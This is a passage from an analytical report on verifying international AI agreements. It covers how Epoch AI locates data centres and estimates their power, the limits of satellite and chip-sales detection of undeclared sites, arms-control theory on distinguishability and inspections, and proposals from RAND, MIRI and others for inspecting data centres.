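Epoch AI, whose estimates of site size appeared earlier, publishes the most detailed public list of large AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, researchers usually start with a lead, such as a company announcement, a news story or an entry in another database, and then look for the exact location. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched free satellite images for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. While studying a Meta site in Ohio, they came across two others, belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

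From above, a large data centre looks much like a warehouse, except for the rows of cooling units with fans on top, the rows of backup generators and the electrical substation around it. American owners normally need a local air-quality permit for diesel generators, and the application may give the number and capacity of the generators, the address, the owner and sometimes the building plans.

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so Epoch can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment:

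computing power supply = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power equipment. Epoch derives a cooling unit's capacity from its type, size and fans, using specifications for hundreds of products. At a Google building in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

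Most estimates are less exact. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the model's results were 77% to 118% of that figure. But Epoch had adjusted the model using those same cases, so its errors at new sites may be larger. Product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be double or half the estimate. When researchers mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they calculated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), an impossible figure for the building. Comparing several independent sources helps to catch such mistakes. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch found six estimates of total power, from 139 to 190 MW, and chose 147 MW.

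Estimating a data centre's computing capacity from its power also requires knowing which chips are inside. If Epoch does not know, it infers them from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. The next table, calculated from Epoch AI's *Data Centers* and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, shows how much the type of chip matters. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip.

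| Site | Power for computing | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.10 |

New Carlisle has the most power but less computing capacity than the next two sites. An analyst who knew only Horinger's power, and assumed chips like those in Colossus 2, would estimate 200,000 H100-equivalents, about two and a half times Epoch's figure of 81,000. (Epoch's figure is also somewhat lower than the earlier rough estimate of nearly 100,000, which was based on Epoch's comparison of the two sites.) A declaration of the type and number of chips would therefore add information that outsiders can't easily get from photographs, and it would be hard to check for the same reason.

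### How much of the world's AI compute the list covers

When Epoch AI launched the catalogue in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44%, and by November 96 sites and 45%. Together, the 96 sites have 15.1 GW of power for computing. The 45% estimate has a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%, partly because Epoch has to estimate how many chips exist in the world to calculate the share.

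The other 55% is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch starts with the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Epoch acknowledges that many data centres below 100 MW attract no news coverage and could add up to a significant share of the total. A small team found close to half of the world's AI compute within a year, mainly from public sources, though the owners were not trying to hide it. A government would have informants and better satellites.

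Most of the listed sites are in the United States, and coverage is thinner elsewhere. Many countries publish few permits, and Chinese substations are often inside plain buildings. Epoch estimates that Horinger will grow to 351 MW by early 2028, but it could not confirm a report that the campus might eventually have up to 50 buildings. Under an agreement between the United States and China, the catalogue would therefore help China check the American list more than it would help the United States check the Chinese one.

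### Whether outsiders would find an undeclared site

A catalogue built from leads does not directly measure the chance of finding a site whose owner has given no lead. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study for the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimated how that chance changes with the site's size. They concluded that satellites reliably reveal a site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws some 10 MW, as long as nobody is deliberately hiding it. At that size the cooling equipment is unusual for the building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents it looks much like that on other commercial buildings, and at 100 there may be nothing distinctive to see.

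The number of candidates also rises quickly as the size threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Analysts could examine every data centre above 10 MW. To find smaller ones, they would also have to consider ordinary businesses, because millions of them use as much electricity as a site with 100 H100s.

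Koopmanschap and Barten think that outsiders could not entirely rule out a hidden data centre of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They present this range as very uncertain, and their 10 MW figure rests on one analysis of public images. The Federation of American Scientists is more sceptical. It considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, even though its study concentrated on larger sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. This is partly because the public has trouble getting recent images, which is less of an obstacle for an intelligence agency.

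Chips can also be traced through sales records, because very few companies make the most advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch's data to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, they attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of small and unknown owners. They expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A state could still hide a lot of computing power within that margin, since Colossus 2 has about a million H100-equivalents. A single site of that size would be very conspicuous, but the chips could be spread across smaller sites.

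The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. It estimates that investigators could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about the group's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. Investigators would find most of these chips in giant data centres and trace the others through the records of manufacturers such as Nvidia and TSMC. This assumes that the companies open their records and that both governments want the search to succeed. Even then, investigators would miss 1.5% of 20.2 million chips, or about 300,000. That is about 14 times as many as the earlier calculation gave for training GPT-5, a leading model of the previous year, in 90 days.

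None of these estimates comes from a trial against a government that was hiding a site, but they bear on MacEachin's argument for inspections, which depends on the risk that outsiders will discover an undeclared site. For a new 100 MW site that risk looks substantial, and outsiders would have many months of construction to notice it. To find a 1 MW site, they would depend largely on informants and purchase records. In the earlier example, better methods shrank the site needed for training to below the 10 MW declaration threshold within 10 to 25 months. At about that size, satellites could also no longer pick it out reliably.

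### What runs inside a known building

Even at the sites it has studied most closely, Epoch AI sometimes does not know who uses the chips or in what proportion, because rental agreements are often secret. Satellite images are more useful during construction than afterwards. The Federation of American Scientists notes that once a data centre is running, the visible signs of activity may be little more than cars in the car park. Thermal images can help show that the machines are on. Power use could show roughly how busy they are, and Epoch puts the average at 60–80% of capacity. But a site uses electricity and gives off heat whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

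Outside observation can check what a declaration says about a site's location, building size and approximate power, and sometimes its ownership, but not whether the site only runs finished models or whether a commercial tenant is its only user. UNSCOM's inspectors had the same difficulty establishing what the fermenters at Al Hakam were used for.

Checking what a data centre is computing would require equipment inside it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special-purpose verification hardware at each site, and a separate data centre that both sides trusted to process the results without exposing companies' secrets. Engineers would first have to design and build that hardware, and data-centre owners would have to let someone install it.

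## Comparative studies: would AI facility declarations do better or worse?

Any inspector or device that checks what a data centre is computing may also reveal its owner's secrets to a rival. Governments have faced this problem with older technologies, and political scientists have compared those cases to explain why states agree to limit some weapons and not others. Several writers have applied the findings to AI.

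### Distinguishability and integration

Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so dual use alone cannot explain why states have limited long-range missiles but not modern drones. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain the difference with two properties of a technology.

Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell permitted from prohibited use, which in their study means civilian from military use. It depends on whether the civilian and military versions of a technology look different, are developed differently, and are deployed in different places, and on how fast an owner could convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, other states need more information to detect a violation and probably need inspections.

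Integration is how widely civilian industry and the armed forces use a technology. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology are likely to see secrets unrelated to the agreement, such as weaknesses in other weapons or a company's production methods. Governments are therefore more reluctant to let them in.

Missile silos and biotechnology are close to opposite extremes in how easily military uses can be distinguished from civilian ones and in how widely the technology is used. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its long-range nuclear missiles in hardened underground silos, while it launched space rockets from well-known surface sites with extensive support equipment. American intelligence could easily tell the two apart. Long-range rockets also had few uses, so inspecting them would reveal fairly little about anything else. In biotechnology, the dangerous agents are microscopic,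 civilian and weapons plants can use the same equipment, and the industry supplies many parts of the economy.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Best prospects for agreement (long-range missiles after 1970) | Agreements that restrict inspectors or do without them (warships, aircraft) |
| Hard to distinguish | Agreements with intrusive inspections (nuclear technology) | A "dead zone" with the worst prospects (biotechnology after 1953, cyber weapons, modern drones) |

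Nuclear technology shows why integration matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so outsiders cannot judge its purpose from a distance. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from West German nuclear plants. But the inspectors would learn little about the country's armed forces, and their visits would assure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. States accepted inspections under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty for much the same reasons.

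### The test on 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tried to list every technology that states have used as a weapon, or as a vehicle for one, in the modern era. They found 24, which gave them 29 cases because some technologies changed character over time. They scored each case high or low on both properties, then used treaty texts, declassified documents and histories of negotiations to find out what had helped or obstructed agreement.

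Sixteen cases were easy to distinguish but widely used, and six were hard to distinguish but had few military uses. Only two were in the most promising category, and five were in the dead zone. The BWC was the only arms control agreement to emerge in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe still count the BWC case in favour of their theory, because serious verification problems left the agreement flawed.

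That is a reasonable view of the BWC, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If both a failed negotiation and a treaty without verification support the theory, only a treaty with working inspections could count against it. Vaynman and Volpe followed written criteria when they scored the technologies, but they already knew how the negotiations had ended. Many of the cases involve the same two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, so they are not independent tests.

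The study avoids the common weakness of relying on a few convenient examples, because it covers a whole list of technologies. It is good evidence that the two properties make negotiations harder, but much weaker evidence that an agreement in the dead zone is impossible, because only five cases fall there.

### Access that reassures can also expose

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) use a mathematical model to analyse the conflict between reassurance and exposure. In the model, one state could secretly build a weapon, and another monitors it and offers concessions in return for restraint. A deal can last only if monitoring catches cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or build weapons of its own.

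If the formula leaves out the lower value that states put on future gains, monitoring deters cheating when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given round, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects it. S is the value both sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, and the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward. G is what the cheat gains from having the weapon, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, because monitoring detects the effort or because the finished weapon becomes known. The right side is the cheat's expected net gain.

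Suppose, with invented values, that S is 10, G is 40 and k is too small to matter. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each round, monitoring must have at least a one-in-three chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20%, the required chance of detection rises to three in four. A quicker route to the weapon therefore requires much closer monitoring, and in AI, stolen weights or better training methods could provide such a route.

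Too much openness would endanger the monitored state's security, so a deal is possible only if the state can safely be open enough to deter cheating. In the model, if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the monitored state could safely be as open as necessary. Some of the American objections to the 2001 protocol fit this reasoning, since the United States feared that it would expose defence and commercial secrets.

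### Iraq, warships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman tested the model on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, on the great powers between the world wars, and on the Cold War. Their account of Iraq draws on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who used captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that it obstructed them to protect Saddam from overthrow. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him, and inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Many American officials did not realise how strongly the fear of overthrow influenced Iraq, and they took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

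This account qualifies UNSCOM's success with Iraq's growth media. Intrusive access helped expose the biological programme, but misuse of that access gave Iraq a reason to resist the inspections that might have shown the programme was over.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections. Such ships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count them. The powers could not agree on limits for aircraft or armies. A factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers, so such limits would have required inspections, and the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

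In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspections at any time and place to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles. They later concluded they could not accept such inspections at their own sites. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors more limited access. The Americans had devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both governments accepted that this approach might miss some violations.

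### How far the cases support a general claim

According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share is a reason to take the cases seriously, but it doesn't show how many independent tests they provide. Coe and Vaynman chose the settings themselves, for variety. They also had to infer governments' motives from archives, and officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons may cite secrecy as a convenient objection.

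Jane Vaynman co-wrote both studies, but they give different reasons why American and Soviet negotiators agreed on missile limits in the SALT talks of the early 1970s after failing to agree on a freeze in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit the growing physical differences between missiles and space rockets, and write that better satellites had little to do with the change. Both developments may have helped, but their effects can't be separated by comparing just two negotiations. If better satellites made the agreement possible, better sensors might be enough for AI. If the physical differences made it possible, states might have to wait until military and civilian AI sites looked different, which may never happen.

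Vaynman adds a political explanation in her 2026 book. She argues that domestic changes such as a new leader or social unrest create uncertainty, which can lead rivals to make agreements they would otherwise avoid. The prospects for an AI agreement might then depend on when governments negotiate as well as on the technology.

### The case for expecting more from AI

Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to fall in the dead zone. They reasoned that any signs of a military purpose would be buried in a system's code, and that governments would not show rivals code related to their other weapons and products. Their prediction concerned AI systems, and they did not test anything like a data centre. They excluded components such as microprocessors, along with the means of production, from their list of 24 technologies. They noted that most of the excluded technologies would have scored as hard to distinguish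 and widely used, so a longer list would not necessarily have made AI look more promising.

Declarations might work better for AI than for biology because the largest AI sites are few, conspicuous and dependent on scarce chips. A biological weapons programme may not need a BSL-4 laboratory, but nobody can currently train a leading model without large numbers of chips.

States could also require every site above a certain size to be declared, whatever its purpose, so that nobody has to distinguish civilian from military work. Coe and Vaynman mention a comparable option from the interwar years, when the powers could have limited mechanised armies by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles. Such a ban would have been easier to check but would have severely disrupted civilian life. A duty to declare data centres would be much less disruptive than a ban, because the owners could keep operating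 them. This is the best reason to think that Vaynman and Volpe's conclusion may be too pessimistic for declarations of computing capacity.

### The case for expecting less

A large data centre is easy to see, but its uses are hard to distinguish because it looks the same from outside whatever it computes. It does worse than a vaccine plant on Vaynman and Volpe's test of conversion speed, because its operator only has to load different software, while the plant's staff would have to change the cultures and perhaps some of the equipment.

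Most large sites are also private, and one site may serve companies, hospitals and a defence ministry at once. An inspector could therefore see the secrets of many organisations that have nothing to do with the agreement. An AI developer's model weights are like a vaccine company's production strain, the most valuable thing a visitor could take.

Copying also reduces the value of late detection. Inspectors who found and closed a secret missile factory would stop it from making more missiles. Closing a secret training site would likewise prevent further training there, but it would not remove a model whose weights the developer had already sent elsewhere.

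### Daley's intermediate position

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, places the computing used for leading AI models "uneasily between" missiles and biotechnology. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation and allow some monitoring of it. The aim would be to reduce surprise, and both countries could continue to develop AI. Daley thinks this is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. A country that expected its lead to be decisive would have no reason to warn its rival.

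To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, monitors might ask about the number of chips, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Better analysis increases the risk of such disclosures. AI tools might work out the pace of a laboratory's experiments from a series of brief compliance reports, and governments would have to consider what future tools could extract from stored data.

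Daley expects these problems to reinforce one another. A government that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves the other side in doubt. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which require more access and increase the fear of spying. His main remedy is "filterability", meaning that a monitoring channel should separate the answer about compliance from all other information and let the monitored party check what the channel collected and passed on. The missile sensor of the 1980s had a similar purpose. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but Daley accepts that nobody has shown the idea would work for AI against a hostile state.

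He also argues that technical evidence cannot settle how much verification is enough. During talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number followed from seismology. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Negotiators on AI would argue similarly about the smallest undeclared training run that monitors must be able to detect, and how quickly they must detect it.

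Daley thinks it makes sense to monitor training compute for now, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and so produces evidence before the model is finished. But he writes that training compute is not "a permanent proxy" for capability, and both the efficiency measurements and the rise of reasoning models support this.

Daley offers no new data, and his argument that the problems reinforce one another is a prediction. The 1987 missile treaty shows that governments can stop the process he describes. Both sides dropped their demand for unlimited access and accepted the remaining doubt. But the treaty limited objects that a sensor could recognise, and there is no equally simple test yet for a rule about computation.

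### What Wasil and colleagues conclude from the BWC

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, look for lessons for AI in five arrangements: the nuclear inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arms, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the BWC, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms exports. They attribute the BWC's failure to detect the Soviet programme to its lack of verification and its reliance on self-reporting. They conclude that an AI agreement would need strong verification, which could include routine and challenge inspections.

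The Soviet record supports much of this, but the other arrangements show that inspections have limits too. The IAEA had the power to inspect Iran's nuclear sites, yet an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret work in 2002. Syria continued to use chemical weapons after joining a treaty with inspections. Russia stopped inspections under the New START treaty in 2022. The five arrangements also differ in members, subject and age, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of verification.

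Wasil and colleagues give two different reasons for the American rejection of the BWC protocol in 2001. Their summary cites concern about proprietary information, while their history of the treaty cites the American view that the measures were too weak to verify compliance. The United States made both objections, and they lead to different advice for AI. Designers who worry about weak measures will want more access to data centres, while those who worry about secrets will want less. (Wasil and colleagues also attribute the draft protocol to VEREX, which had only listed possible measures.)

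### Declarations in the AI proposals

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into declared and undeclared computing. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work was what the owner claimed, and rule out undeclared work in both known and hidden data centres. The paper covers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. It was a working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, drew on 18 expert interviews and had not yet gone through formal peer review.

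Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to carry them out:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The power sensors would allow a calculation much like UNSCOM's with growth media. If a site used more power than its declared work needed, the owner would have to explain the difference. Secure chips and monitoring devices could probably be circumvented until engineers solved a long list of problems. Governments could use whistleblowers and interviews sooner, but the results would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. Biopreparat operated for about 16 years before Pasechnik defected, so whistleblowers may come forward late.

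Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, rely more on inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections of data centres can often replace technical methods that do not exist yet. The institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require states to gather their AI chips in declared facilities, where inspectors could confirm that the chips were present and monitor their use. The institute expects large sites to be straightforward, because intelligence agencies probably know where they are. For smaller sites, an international body would coordinate national authorities. A government could cheat by holding back chips from small sites and certifying that it had collected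 them all.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative prefers equipment to site visits for verification. Its *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes special-purpose verification hardware and a data centre that both sides trust.

Two other proposals borrow from older treaties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) follows the Chemical Weapons Convention, with audits of major data centres and challenge inspections of suspicious ones. Cloud computing companies would also keep usage records linked to their customers' verified identities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests inspecting only the largest clusters. Inspectors might examine a random selection of chips or racks, only to check for tampering with the remote monitoring equipment. The proposal recommends this restraint because American drug companies lobbied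 against the BWC protocol to protect their trade secrets.

All these proposals add checks that the biological forms lack, so their success would be weak evidence that declarations work on their own. Among them, examining a few racks for tampering would expose much less than monitoring every declared chip, but it would depend on the monitoring equipment being sound.

### Laboratories, vaccine plants and data centres compared

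In the table, "measured" means someone has counted or recorded the figure, "estimated" means it comes from an uncertain calculation, and "argued" means it is a judgement based on past cases or on how the technology works. Every entry for the biological sites is "argued", so the comparison rests more on judgement than on data.

| | BSL-4 laboratories | Vaccine plants | AI data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
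| Number | Few enough for outsiders to map one by one (argued) | Hard to total from the forms, which omit animal vaccine plants (argued) | 96 large AI sites in Epoch AI's catalogue (measured); 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 MW (estimated) |
| Visibility | Known mainly from public records (argued) | Buildings visible, key equipment indoors (argued) | Satellites reliably reveal AI sites of about 10 MW if nobody hides them (estimated) |
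| Ownership | Mostly governments and public institutes (argued) | Companies and public institutes (argued) | Mostly private companies, sometimes with tenants (argued) |
| Tie to the capability | Weak, because many weapons agents need only level 3 or below (argued) | Moderate for bulk production, weaker for small-scale work (argued) | Strong for training a leading model, which takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips (estimated); weak for running one copy (argued) |
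| Distinguishability | Low, because defensive and offensive research look alike (argued) | Low, because the same fermenters serve both purposes (argued) | Low, because the same chips do civilian and military work (argued) |
| Speed of change | Slow for buildings, faster for research methods (argued) | Slow for buildings, faster for production methods (argued) | Fast, with the compute needed for a fixed capability falling perhaps 3- to 60-fold a year (estimated) |
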